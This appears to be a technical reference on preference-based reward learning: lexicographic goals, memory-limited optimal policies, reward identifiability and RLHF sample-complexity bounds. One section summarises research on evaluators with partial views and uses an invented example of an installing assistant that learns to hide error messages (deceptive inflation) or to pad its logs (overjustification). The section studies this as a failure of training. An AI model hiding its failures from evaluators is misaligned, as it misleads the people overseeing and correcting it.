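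Tie-breaking seems a better way to express caution than the unacceptable-risk score. If an unavoidable bridge adds the same risk to two routes, the person still cares which is shorter. But under tie-breaking, no gain in u₂ can make up for any increase in u₁'s losses. Weng objects to a similar ranking by counts of rewards, in which one more of the best reward outweighs a hundred of the second-best. Tie-breaking is also unstable when plans nearly tie on u₁, since a tiny error in the estimated number of injuries can outweigh any number of deliveries.

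Goals of this kind do have a reward if rewards may be lists of numbers. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on a theorem by Hausner, in which dropping continuity turns utilities into vectors. These vectors are compared *lexicographically*, by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. They characterise the corresponding rewards for memoryless preferences, and report that optimal policies keep many desirable properties of the ordinary case. Those properties can fail, they note, in problems that set a limit on an expected quantity, such as the van with a minimum safety score.

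### Does an optimal policy use only optimal actions?

An action is optimal after a history h if, assuming optimal behaviour from then on, it leads to a lottery at least as good as any other action would. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that every optimal policy gives the same set of optimal actions, so the set depends only on the history. They then claim that a policy is optimal if and only if it takes only optimal actions after every attainable history.

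The "if" part is correct, by the mixture lemma. The "only if" part needs a further condition. The following check is this reference's own.

Suppose a robot can ring a doorbell, which someone will certainly answer, or do nothing. The person wants some chance of an answer and values any positive chance as much as certainty, so a lottery scores 1 if an answer is possible and 0 otherwise. A mixture of two lotteries gets the higher of their scores, so mixing both sides of a comparison with the same third lottery cannot reverse it, and weak independence holds. A robot that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ring scores 1, so its policy is optimal even though half the time it does nothing, an action that scores 0.

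The proof refers to the second part of the main theorem, which compares a policy's whole lottery with the lottery from each action. An optimal policy passes that comparison, but it doesn't follow that each action the policy uses is optimal, because under weak independence a mixture can be exactly as good as its best component even if the other components are worse.

Either of two conditions closes the gap:

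- *The policy is deterministic.* After h, its lottery is the lottery of the single action it takes, so that action must be at least as good as the others.
- *The preferences satisfy full independence.* Then giving any positive probability to a worse action makes the mixture strictly worse than the best action alone.

The claim therefore holds for rewards and for tie-breaking. It also holds for unacceptable risk with a negative β, even though full independence fails in that case. If the best action is safe, any chance of taking a worse one lowers the expected utility or introduces a risk, and if the best action is risky, any chance of taking a worse one raises the risk.

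The existence theorem doesn't depend on the claim, but a designer who uses the set of optimal actions as a test might wrongly reject a randomised policy.

### Agents with limited memory

Backward induction over histories soon becomes impractical. With two actions, two colours of lamp and ten decisions, the robot may have to act at any of 349,525 histories. Real agents keep a summary of their history instead, such as the last few observations. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this summary a *feature*, and ask when an agent whose actions depend only on the feature can still be optimal. Their definition constrains only histories of equal length, so the agent's actions may also depend on the time step.

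Their criterion requires every group of attainable histories with the same length and the same summary to have a common optimal action, meaning a single action that is optimal after every history in the group.

Suppose a robot passes an arrow pointing left or right and then comes to a fork, where the treasure lies in the direction of the arrow. The only optimal action at the fork is to follow the arrow. If the robot remembers only its latest observation, it can't be optimal, because the fork looks the same whichever arrow it passed. It can be optimal if it remembers its last two observations.

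The previous argument has the same gap here. If any positive chance of finding the treasure counts as much as certainty, the forgetful robot can toss a coin at the fork and be optimal after both histories, although the two histories share no optimal action. A shared optimal action is always sufficient for such a policy to exist, and it is necessary if we consider only deterministic policies or if the preferences satisfy full independence.

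The criterion can also be stricter than a designer needs. In the earlier example, a person wants a different lunch on Monday and Tuesday, and the robot knows only which day it is. On Tuesday it should order pasta if Monday's lunch was pizza, and pizza if it was pasta. No single action is optimal in both cases, so no policy with this memory is optimal. Yet "pizza on Monday, pasta on Tuesday" gives the person what they want and needs no memory of Monday. It fails only if Monday's lunch was pasta, which a robot following this policy would never have ordered. A designer who is confident that the robot will carry out its first order could accept a policy that is best when judged from the start.

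### Goals built from short windows

Checking for a common optimal action requires already knowing the optimal actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore offer two conditions, one on the goal and one on the environment, that are easier to verify and together guarantee that an optimal policy with limited memory exists.

The condition on the goal is that only frequencies matter. Let Xₜ be the agent's summary at time t and Aₜ its action. Choose non-negative weights γₜ for the dates, not all zero. The frequency of summary x together with action a under lottery ℓ is

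f(x, a | ℓ) = Σ γₜ P_ℓ(Xₜ = x, Aₜ = a) / Σ γₜ, with both sums over t

With equal weights, this is the expected share of steps on which the agent has summary x and takes action a. In a five-step corridor run, a robot that goes straight from cell 1 to the treasure and stays there spends two-fifths of its steps at the treasure. A robot that first steps back to cell 0 reaches the treasure only at the end, so it spends none of its steps there.

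The frequencies add up to 1, so they form a lottery over pairs of a summary and an action. Suppose that ≽° ranks such lotteries. We can use it to define a ranking of whole runs:

ℓ ≽ ℓ′ exactly when f(ℓ) ≽° f(ℓ′)

If the summary is a *window* of the last k observations and the actions between them, ≽° ranks lotteries over short clips. This lets us build preferences over long runs from preferences over partial trajectories. Weng had already compared histories by counting how often each reward occurs in them.

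The condition on the environment is the *Markov feature assumption*. If two attainable histories of equal length have the same summary, then

- each action leads to the same probabilities for the next observation, and
- the same action and observation lead to the same next summary.

A sliding window always meets the second requirement, since the agent drops the oldest entry and adds the newest. The first is harder to meet. In a conversation, for example, the user's next message would have to depend only on the last few messages. Colaço Carr and colleagues call the assumption strong and leave weakening it to future work.

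If ≽° is a total preorder with weak independence and the Markov feature assumption holds, some policy with limited memory is optimal. The frequencies over a whole run are a mixture of those before time t and those from t onwards. After a given history, the earlier part is the same for all policies, so by weak independence a policy with better future frequencies is at least as good overall. Under the Markov feature assumption, those future frequencies depend only on the time, the summary and what the agent does next, so backward induction can use summaries instead of histories. If the lamp robot's summary is the current colour, there are 19 cases to consider instead of 349,525.

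This result covers some goals without a numerical reward. For example, a van could first minimise the share of steps it spends on dangerous crossings, then maximise the share on which it delivers a parcel.

Another theorem connects windows to ordinary rewards. The ranking ≽° can satisfy all the conditions of the expected utility theorem exactly when there is a reward r(x, a) such that

ℓ ≽ ℓ′ exactly when the expected value of Σ γₜ r(Xₜ, Aₜ) is at least as high under ℓ as under ℓ′

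For one direction, we apply the expected utility theorem to lotteries over pairs of a summary and an action. This gives a number r(x, a) for each pair, and averaging these numbers by frequency gives the weighted sum of rewards divided by the total weight. For the other direction, we define ≽° by the average of r. When γₜ = γᵗ, the sum is the discounted return. A Markov reward therefore assumes both that only frequencies matter and that the person's ranking of frequencies satisfies the expected utility axioms.

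Several rankings ≽° can produce the same ranking of runs. If every run has one Monday and one Tuesday, adding 1 to all of Monday's rewards and subtracting 1 from all of Tuesday's doesn't change how any two runs compare, but it does change how ≽° ranks a lottery that consists only of Mondays.

A good summary is needed even without a reward. Suppose the summary records only the day, and the person prefers any varied menu to any repeated one. An equal mixture of the two varied menus has the same frequencies as an equal mixture of the two repeated menus, so the person must be indifferent between the mixtures. But by the mixture lemma, the first mixture is at least as good as the worse varied menu, and the second is no better than the better repeated menu, so the person must prefer the first mixture. Because of this contradiction, ≽° can't satisfy even weak independence with this summary. The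 summary has to include what the person ate the day before.

Two further problems arise if ≽° comes from human comparisons. People compare single clips, but ≽° must rank lotteries over clips, and Weng's example shows that a ranking of individual items may not determine the best policy. People may also judge a clip by what they expect to follow it. Treating that judgement as a preference about how often the clip should occur repeats the confusion between means and ends that Marklund and colleagues warned about. Frequencies of short windows define the right goal only if people value the contents of those windows for their own sake.

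### Infinite horizons and infinite sets

The existence theorem applies when the number of steps is fixed and the sets of actions and observations are finite. If any of these conditions fails, an optimal policy may not exist.

Backward induction starts from the last step, so it can't be used when there isn't one. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a prize keeps growing until the agent collects it. Someone who wants the largest expected prize satisfies full independence. But without a deadline, no policy is optimal, because waiting one more step is always better than collecting now, and waiting forever earns nothing. If there is a deadline at step T, the optimal policy is to collect then.

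Comparing infinite runs is difficult even when the rewards are bounded. One natural criterion, *overtaking*, calls a policy optimal if its running total of expected rewards eventually matches or exceeds that of every rival, apart from differences that vanish in the limit. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, adapts an example in which no such policy exists. The agent makes a single choice between two streams of rewards:

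| Choice | Rewards |
|---|---|
| First stream | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … |
| Second stream | c, 2, 0, 2, 0, … |

The first stream's lead alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, each stream keeps overtaking the other. The long-run average is too coarse, because it rates the streams as equal even if c is a million. Averaging the lead itself is a compromise. This gives 1 − c, so the first stream is at least as good as the second if c is at most 1.

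Marklund and Van Roy's criterion, which lets the discount approach 1, agrees with this compromise on the two streams. Under this criterion, every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning it depends only on the current state. Jonsson also identifies conditions on preferences over reward streams under which optimal policies exist, but considers this only a partial answer. The framework compares expected rewards, so it can't describe someone who cares about risk.

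For infinite processes without numerical rewards, Sobel showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal. The search can therefore be limited to stationary policies, though an optimal one may not exist. More recently, *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* gives conditions, stated in terms of order, under which Bellman's principle holds and standard algorithms converge.

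When there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy, even for a single decision. If a van may drive at any speed strictly below a limit, and faster is better, then no permitted speed is best, because a slightly higher one is also permitted. Allowing the limit itself solves this example, but in general some condition has to ensure that a best action exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues leave infinite sets of actions and observations, which they consider important for robotics, to future work.

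The mixture lemma replaces one continuation at a time, so the process never finishes if there are infinitely many possible observations. With a continuous sensor, each exact reading also has probability zero, so requiring a policy to behave well after every history of non-zero probability no longer constrains what it does after a reading.

If we extend the requirement to all possible readings, even full independence and continuity are not enough to guarantee an optimal policy, as another example constructed for this reference shows. A sensor gives a reading drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, and the robot then presses a button or waits. To score a lottery, the person considers only runs that include a press. They add the probabilities of the runs that each have positive probability, then subtract any probability spread continuously over the others. The score of a mixture of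 lotteries is the weighted average of their scores, so the preferences satisfy both conditions. Once the reading is known, pressing makes one particular run certain and scores 1, while waiting scores 0. Before the reading, a plan to press at every reading spreads the probability continuously and scores −1, while a plan to wait still scores 0. No policy is therefore best at both times. These preferences are as strange as those in the lamp example, but a theorem for continuous sensors would need an extra condition to exclude them.

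## Which goals the comparisons can and cannot tell apart

A learner may be unable to find the best policy even when one exists, because different goals can produce the same answers. If people answered every question in a data set an unlimited number of times, the learner would know only the probability p(h, h′) for each pair in the data set. The rewards that reproduce all these probabilities form the *feasible set*. The reward is *identifiable* if this set has only one member.

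A designer usually needs less than that. If every reward in the feasible set leads to the same best policy, the learner can use any of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Data are sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would generate the same data also give the same result for that purpose. For example, rewards of −1 and −2 per step lead to the same route through the corridor, but saving a step may be worth one unit of electricity under the second and not under the first. Data that can't separate these rewards are therefore sufficient for steering the robot but not for setting its energy budget.

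### A constant added to every reward

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, under either partial return or bootstrapped return. A learner that sees only such clips therefore can't tell the new rewards from the original ones, even when the constant reverses the goal. In the corridor, c = 2 changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, going straight from cell 1 to the treasure then has a discounted return of 2.71, while wandering forever has a return of 10, so the agent avoids the treasure.

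The constant is harmless under Marklund and Van Roy's long-run criterion, where runs never end and the robot keeps collecting it at every step in cell 4.

Comparisons between clips of different lengths reveal the constant. Under partial return, people choose the one-step clip A over the two-step clip B 73 per cent of the time if each step has a reward of −1, and 27 per cent of the time if each step has a reward of 1. In one of their proofs, Skalse and colleagues compare a single step with an empty clip. The empty clip scores 0, so how often people choose the single step determines that step's reward.

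This works less well with people who judge a clip by the future they imagine, because they reveal each reward only relative to the average they expect, as the pessimist in the corridor does.

### Reward exchanged for end value

People who follow bootstrapped return leave a second ambiguity, because a learner can move credit between the reward and the value of the end state. Suppose actions have certain outcomes, so that action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′. Choose any function φ of the state and define

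r_φ(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ(s′) − φ(s)

V_φ(s) = V(s) − φ(s)

Over a clip, the terms for the intermediate states cancel, and the φ(sₙ) left over from the rewards cancels against the one in V_φ(sₙ):

Σ r_φ(sₜ, aₜ) + V_φ(sₙ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

The score changes only by the start state's φ. If two clips start in the same state, their scores change by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal φ.

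For example, let φ be 3 in cell 2 of the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The altered reward is 2 for stepping into cell 2 and −4 for stepping out, and the cell's value falls from −2 to −5.

| Clip | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 → 0 | −5 | −5 |
| B: 1 → 2 → 3 | −3 | −3 |
| C: 2 → 3 | −2 | −5 |

Comparing A with B doesn't distinguish the original functions from the altered ones, but comparing B with C does. People choose B over C 27 per cent of the time under the original functions and would choose it 88 per cent of the time under the altered ones.

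The altered reward doesn't change the ranking of routes, because every route from a given cell to the treasure gains the same total, φ(4) minus the φ of the starting cell. This kind of change is called *potential shaping*. With a discount γ, the added term becomes γφ(s′) − φ(s), and Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and others (1999) with the general result that adding it preserves the optimal policies of every Markov decision process. Setting φ = V∗ turns the true reward into the advantage, which is why a learner that sees only possible clips with a common start can't tell the two apart.

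Skalse and colleagues require φ to be zero in any state where a run ends, but a learner can violate this if nothing enforces it. Suppose the corridor had a treasure worth 10 on the left and one worth 5 on the right, and reaching either ended the run. Let φ be −10 at the left treasure and 0 elsewhere. The reward for reaching the left treasure then drops to 0, and V there rises to 10. All clips that start before the end keep their scores, even if they start in different cells. But once the learner discards V, as it is designed to, the agent goes to the smaller treasure on the right. The learner can prevent this by fixing V at zero wherever a run ends, provided people also expect nothing further there.

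Random outcomes can help. If the same action in the same state leads once to x and once to y, and the reward depends only on the state and action, then a comparison of the two steps depends only on V(x) − V(y). If the reward may also depend on the outcome, the ambiguity returns, because a difference in reward could also explain the preference.

When people's preferences follow cumulative advantage, no choice of start states helps tell a reward function apart from a shaped version of it. Shaping lowers Q∗(s, a) and V∗(s) by the same φ(s), so every advantage stays the same.

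### What people's mistakes reveal

So far, the learner could use the exact probability of each choice. Someone who never made a mistake would reveal only how they rank the options, and a ranking is not always enough when outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose a van can take a reliable road or a risky one that turns out well or badly with equal probability. A good trip on the risky road is worth 3 and a bad one 0, for an average of 1.5. The van should therefore take the risky road if the reliable one is worth 1, but not if it is worth 2. In both cases an infallible judge prefers the good trip to the reliable one and the reliable one to the bad one. A fallible judge who follows the logit model is more informative, because they choose the reliable trip over the bad one 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second.

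Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of answer leaves open when people follow partial return, with a known noise level and a discount below 1:

| Unlimited answers of this kind | What they leave open | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit choices between possible clips of any length, including none | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Logit choices between complete runs | Potential shaping with the same φ in all starting states, and rewards for steps no run can reach | Yes |
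| Error-free choices between possible clips of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except which steps are better and which are worth zero | Not always |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete runs | The scale, the same kind of shaping, and rewards for steps no run can reach | Yes |

The third row is compatible with the Alignment Theorem, for which error-free choices are enough, because the two results allow different clips. Marklund and Van Roy let a clip repeat any step in any order, so long clips can stand in for gambles. Skalse and colleagues allow only clips that can happen. In one of their examples, one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ. Doing the first twice ties with doing the second once, which fixes the ratio of the rewards. In another example, only one step earns anything and the agent can't return to take it again,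 so any positive reward for that step fits the choices.

Everything the logit model adds depends on people making mistakes the way it assumes, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose people instead choose the worse trip 10 per cent of the time, whatever the clips show. Then 90 per cent of the time they choose the good trip over the reliable one, the reliable one over the bad one, and the good one over the bad one. By symmetry, the best logit fit puts the reliable trip's value exactly halfway between the other two. The learner therefore concludes that both roads are equally good, whether the reliable road is really worth 1 or 2.

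A designer can test for this failure. Under the logit model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so two linked comparisons with odds of 9 to 1 each imply that the good trip should be preferred to the bad one with odds of 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent of the time. If the observed frequency is 90 per cent, the model is wrong.

If the noise level is unknown, the learner can't tell large rewards judged carelessly from small rewards judged carefully. The comparisons therefore don't determine the scale of the rewards, but the best policy doesn't depend on that scale.

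### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The feasible set contains the true reward only if the learner is right about what people are judging. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider a person who sees only some of what the agent does. The person forms a belief B(τ | o) about which run τ lies behind the observations o, then follows the logit model using the expected return under that belief. A learner that ignores this, and assumes the person saw everything, recovers the *apparent return* instead of the true return G:

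G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o) G(τ′), with the sum over all runs τ′

Here, o is what the person sees of τ. Lang and colleagues prove that when a given run always produces the same observations, ordinary preference learning recovers G_obs up to a constant.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who sees an empty log thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant tried nothing and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure.

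| What happened | What the person sees | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Empty log | −5 | −1 |
| Nothing tried | Empty log | 0 | −1 |

If half of all installations work, trying and showing any error has an average true return of 1, while trying and hiding errors has 0.5. But the apparent returns are 1 for showing errors and 2.5 for hiding them, so the trained assistant hides them. More comparisons would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

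According to Lang and colleagues, a suboptimal policy learned this way must have at least one of two faults compared with the optimal policy. In *deceptive inflation*, people overestimate the agent's performance more than they would under the optimal policy, as with the hidden errors. In *overjustification*, the agent sacrifices some performance to stop people underestimating it, for example by cluttering its output with long logs proving it was working. The problem would disappear if the person knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because an empty log from an assistant that always tries and always hides its errors can only mean failure.

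Even if the learner knows the person's belief, it can infer only that 0.8 times the return of trying nothing plus 0.2 times the return of a hidden failure equals −1. Many pairs of returns satisfy this equation. The true pair is 0 and −5, but −2 and 3 fit equally well and would make a hidden failure a good result. Lang and colleagues show that the feedback determines the returns up to a constant and a set of such trade-offs, which they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity sometimes vanishes, because returns are sums of rewards for individual states, so clips in which people can see the failure may also determine the value of a hidden one. In other cases, it is large enough to permit an arbitrarily bad policy.

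Their repair improved performance in small experiments, but it requires a good model of what people believe about things they can't see.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Most algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

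minimise over x the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. They call the resulting worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that purpose. This measure gives the designer a number, whereas the test of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or no.

In one demonstration, a simulated person named Alice assigns values to objects on a road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers one driving policy to another. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback (one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories), the rewards that still fit imply differences from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an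 arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by up to 1.64.

A robust choice isn't always a sensible one. Suppose a corridor robot starts in cell 1, its run stops after 10 steps if it hasn't reached the treasure, and the learner can't tell whether each step has a reward of −1 or +1. Going straight to the treasure earns 7 less than staying away if the reward is +1, and 7 more if it is −1. The smallest worst-case expected loss is 3.5, which the robot can achieve by tossing a coin to choose between the two plans. The 3.5 is more useful than the plan that achieves it, because the designer can see from the size of the loss that the learner should ask another question before the robot is deployed.

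The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm treats each comparison as a strict constraint, so one wrong answer can exclude the true reward.

### When the environment changes

Ambiguities that are harmless in the training environment may matter in another. For example, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best if the robot can end a run early.

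Potential shaping remains harmless when the environment changes only if the reward records where each step leads. Suppose someone opens a passage from cell 0 of the corridor to the treasure, and the learned reward is the old advantage, which is the true reward shaped with φ = V∗. If we apply the shaping formula to the new step, it earns −1 + 0 + 4 = 3. The long way round earns 0, so the robot uses the passage. But if the learner stored one number for each state and action, moving left from cell 0 still earns −1, the advantage of bumping into the wall, and the robot takes the long way. Recording the next state isn't enough by itself, because the new step was impossible before the passage opened, so no comparison of old clips constrains its reward.

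If rewards depend on random outcomes and people judge by cumulative advantage, their comparisons also can't determine the reward for each outcome. Suppose an action leads to x or y with equal probability, with rewards of 0 and 2. Its advantage depends on these rewards only through their average, 1, so rewards of 11 and −9 fit just as well. If x becomes nine times as likely as y, the average falls to 0.2 under the true rewards but rises to 9 under the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, for any average, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that new average. This problem doesn't arise when people judge by partial return, since they respond to the outcome they see.

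### Questions that remove each ambiguity

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that both clips in a pair have the same length and start in the same state. This keeps the question simple for people, but it leaves the constant and the potential undetermined if they follow bootstrapped return. A designer who needs to determine them has to vary the questions:

| What is undetermined | Comparisons that settle it |
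|---|---|
| A constant added to every reward | Clips of different lengths |
| The split between reward and end value | Clips with different starts, including some that begin where a run ends |
| Strength of preference | The same pair many times, or long clips that mix good and bad steps in different proportions |
| The value of hidden events | Clips that show the events, or the agent's full log |
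| Rewards for different outcomes of one action | Clips of the same action turning out differently, or answers from environments with different probabilities |
| Rewards for steps that are impossible in training | Clips from an environment where those steps can happen |

For people who follow bootstrapped return, one type of question settles both of the first two rows. It compares a clip of a single step, such as 2 → 3, with a clip of only the state where that step ends, here a robot already in cell 3. The value of cell 3 cancels, leaving the reward for the step. If that reward is −1, people choose the step 27 per cent of the time. In the random example, asking this question once about each outcome would also distinguish rewards of 0 and 2 from rewards of 11 and −9.

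Such a question may be hard to answer, though, because the second clip is a still picture, and Christiano and colleagues got much worse results from single frames than from clips. It is easier to compare two moving clips of different lengths that start in different states and end in the same one. This comparison carries similar information, spread over several steps.

Combining two sources also helps if each can separate some rewards that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that two such sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone. They find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting answers in several environments. In the example with random outcomes, people who judge by cumulative advantage reveal one average reward when x and y are equally likely and another when x is nine times as likely as y. If the learner knows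 those averages are 1 and 0.2, the rewards can only be 0 for x and 2 for y.

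## How many comparisons a performance guarantee needs

With unlimited answers, a learner would know every choice probability exactly. A real data set is finite, so the learner can only estimate these probabilities, and the policy it computes from the estimates may be worse than the best one. A performance guarantee bounds this shortfall. It is a precise version of the stability condition, which requires that small errors in the data cause only small losses.

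### What a guarantee states

The *loss* of a policy is the best possible expected return minus the policy's own. In *offline* learning, the learner works from a fixed data set. A guarantee usually states that with n comparisons, the learned policy's loss is below some bound ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for data sets in which people happen to choose the worse clip unusually often. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

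In *online* learning, the agent requests comparisons while it acts. The guarantee then limits the *regret*, which here means the total loss over all rounds. Knox and colleagues use the word differently, for a quantity measured on a single clip. If the regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

Most of the results below share three assumptions:

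- Some reward expresses the person's goal. (The next section considers preferences without one.)
- People choose according to a known noise model, usually the logit model with partial return as the score.
- The reward belongs to a class that the learner knows in advance, and scores stay within known limits.

### Fitting a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a learner whose reward is a weighted sum. The designer describes each step by d known numbers, its *features* φ(s, a), such as whether a van crosses a field or picks up a parcel. The reward is

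r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s, a)

and the learner has to find the weights θ. Let Φ(h) be the sum of the features over the steps of a clip, and let xᵢ be the difference in Φ between the two clips of the i-th pair. The difference in their partial returns is then θ · xᵢ.

The learner chooses the weights that make the observed choices most probable, which statisticians call the *maximum-likelihood* fit. If these weights differ from the true ones by e, Zhu and colleagues measure the error by

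E = √( (1/n) Σ (e · xᵢ)² )

This is the typical error in the predicted score difference, taken over the pairs in the data. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

E ≤ C √(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ√n)

apart from a small correction when some combinations of weights never affect a comparison in the data. C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all the score differences that can occur.

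The proof compares how the fitting loss, the quantity that the learner minimises, changes near the true weights:

1. The fitting loss curves upwards. For a pair with score difference z, the curvature is the slope of the logistic function, 1/(2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), which is at least γ. An error of size E therefore raises the fitting loss by an amount proportional to γE².
2. The fitting loss also has a slight slope at the true weights, because the observed choices never match their probabilities exactly. The deviations in different answers partly cancel, leaving a slope of about √((d + log(1/δ))/n).
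3. The fitted weights explain the data at least as well as the true ones. What they gain from the slope, at most the slope times E, must therefore be at least what they lose through the curvature. Dividing both by γE gives the bound.

The bound says nothing about pairs unlike those in the data.

### Why the best-fitting reward can give a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues use an example with four options to show that this gap can ruin a policy. In a concrete version of it, a van can take a muddy shortcut or the main road, and can pick up an extra parcel or not. The shortcut has a reward of −1 and the parcel 0.1. People compare the shortcut with and without the parcel very many times, but they compare the shortcut with the main road only once, with no parcel on either route.

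| Plan | True reward | Fitted reward if the single answer favours the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, parcel | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut, no parcel | −1 | 1.4 |
| Main road, no parcel | 0 | 0 |
| Main road, parcel | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the logit model, the single answer favours the shortcut 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the best fit makes the shortcut as attractive as the limits on the weights allow. The van then takes the shortcut with the parcel and loses 1 compared with the best plan. More comparisons of the two shortcut plans don't help, because they only improve the estimate of what the parcel is worth.

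The fit itself behaves as the theorem guarantees. An error in the shortcut's weight affects one pair in n, so it contributes less to E as n grows. Zhu and colleagues ran a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons and confirmed that E shrank while the policy stayed bad.

The example is deliberately lopsided. If people compared the shortcut with the main road 11 times instead of once, the chance of a majority for the shortcut would fall to about 5 per cent. Ten more comparisons of these two routes would therefore help more than a million badly chosen ones, but someone who receives a finished data set can't collect any more.

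### Choosing a policy pessimistically

A *pessimistic* learner fixes this by considering all the weights that fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting ones. These weights form a *confidence set*, which contains the true weights with high probability. The learner scores each policy by its lowest value under any weights in the set, then picks the policy with the highest score.

The learner has to measure each policy against a reference, because comparisons reveal only differences in score. Let Φ(π) be the expected features of a run under policy π, and v the features of the reference. The learner chooses the policy π that maximises the smallest value of θ · (Φ(π) − v) over all θ in the confidence set. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

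In the example, let the reference be the main road without the parcel. With high probability, the confidence set contains the true weight of −1 for the shortcut, so the worst case for either shortcut plan is −0.9 or lower. The van then takes the main road and loses at most 0.1. With enough comparisons, the estimate of the parcel's value becomes precise enough that the van also picks it up.

Suppose the true weights are in the confidence set. The chosen policy is then at least as good as its own worst case, which is at least as good as the worst case of the optimal policy. So the loss can't exceed the gap between the optimal policy's true value and its worst case. This gives the guarantee

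loss ≤ 2C √(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ√n) × coverage

where *coverage* is the greatest error in comparing the optimal policy with the reference that an error of E = 1 on the data allows. A smaller number means better coverage. The data need to cover only the optimal policy, since pessimism keeps the learner away from policies about which it knows little. If the learner simply maximised the fitted reward, the data would also have to cover whatever policy it ended up choosing.

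Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out another advantage. If the reference is the behaviour that produced the data, a pessimistic policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that behaviour, however poorly the data cover the optimal policy.

Language models are often trained with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. Zhu and colleagues see this as a form of pessimism, which is plausible, although the penalty depends on how far the model departs from that behaviour and not directly on which comparisons people have made.

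### Putting numbers into the bound

Rearranging the guarantee shows how many comparisons it needs. Leaving out the unspecified constant,

n = coverage² × (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²ε²)

Suppose there are d = 10 features, each clip has 5 steps, and the reward per step is between 0 and 0.4. The scores of two clips then differ by at most 2, so 1/γ = 2 + e² + e⁻² ≈ 9.5. Suppose also that coverage is 1, the acceptable loss ε is 0.1, and δ is 0.05.

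| Change from the starting values | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| None | 118,000 |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 209,000 |
| Half the acceptable loss | 472,000 |
| Coverage of 2 instead of 1 | 472,000 |
| Clips of 10 steps instead of 5 | 4.2 million |
| Rewards up to 0.8 instead of 0.4 | 4.2 million |

Only the ratios between the rows are meaningful, because the true constant isn't 1. Doubling the number of features nearly doubles the number of comparisons required, but doubling the length of the clips or the range of the rewards multiplies it by 35, because 1/γ grows exponentially with the largest difference in score. If one clip scores 4 higher than another, people choose the worse one less than 2 per cent of the time, and the learner can estimate the size of the difference only from those rare choices.

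The formula for γ in Zhu and colleagues' theorem for whole trajectories must contain a misprint. The printed version leaves out the growing exponential, so the horizon looks harmless and γ is at least 1/3. But the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, and their proof for single actions includes the missing term.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for any method, there are problems on which the loss is at least proportional to coverage × √(d/n). No method can therefore improve on how their guarantee depends on those three quantities. But this lower bound doesn't contain γ, so it leaves open whether the exponential growth is unavoidable or a weakness of the analysis.

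In practice, typical problems seem to need far fewer comparisons than the bound. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons, though they used neural networks to which this theorem doesn't apply.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Zhan and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for any class of scoring functions, including those that depend on the whole trajectory. Their bound replaces d with the logarithm of a measure of the class's size. For linear rewards, this logarithm is about d, so their result nearly matches the earlier one. If the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, the bound gains a second term that shrinks at the same rate.

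This generality makes computation harder, because the learner has to find the best fit in the whole class and then solve a worst-case planning problem, which Zhan and colleagues describe as hard in general. Practical methods only approximate it. In 2025, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* still called the theory of offline preference learning "relatively limited" and named ensuring sufficient caution as a primary challenge.

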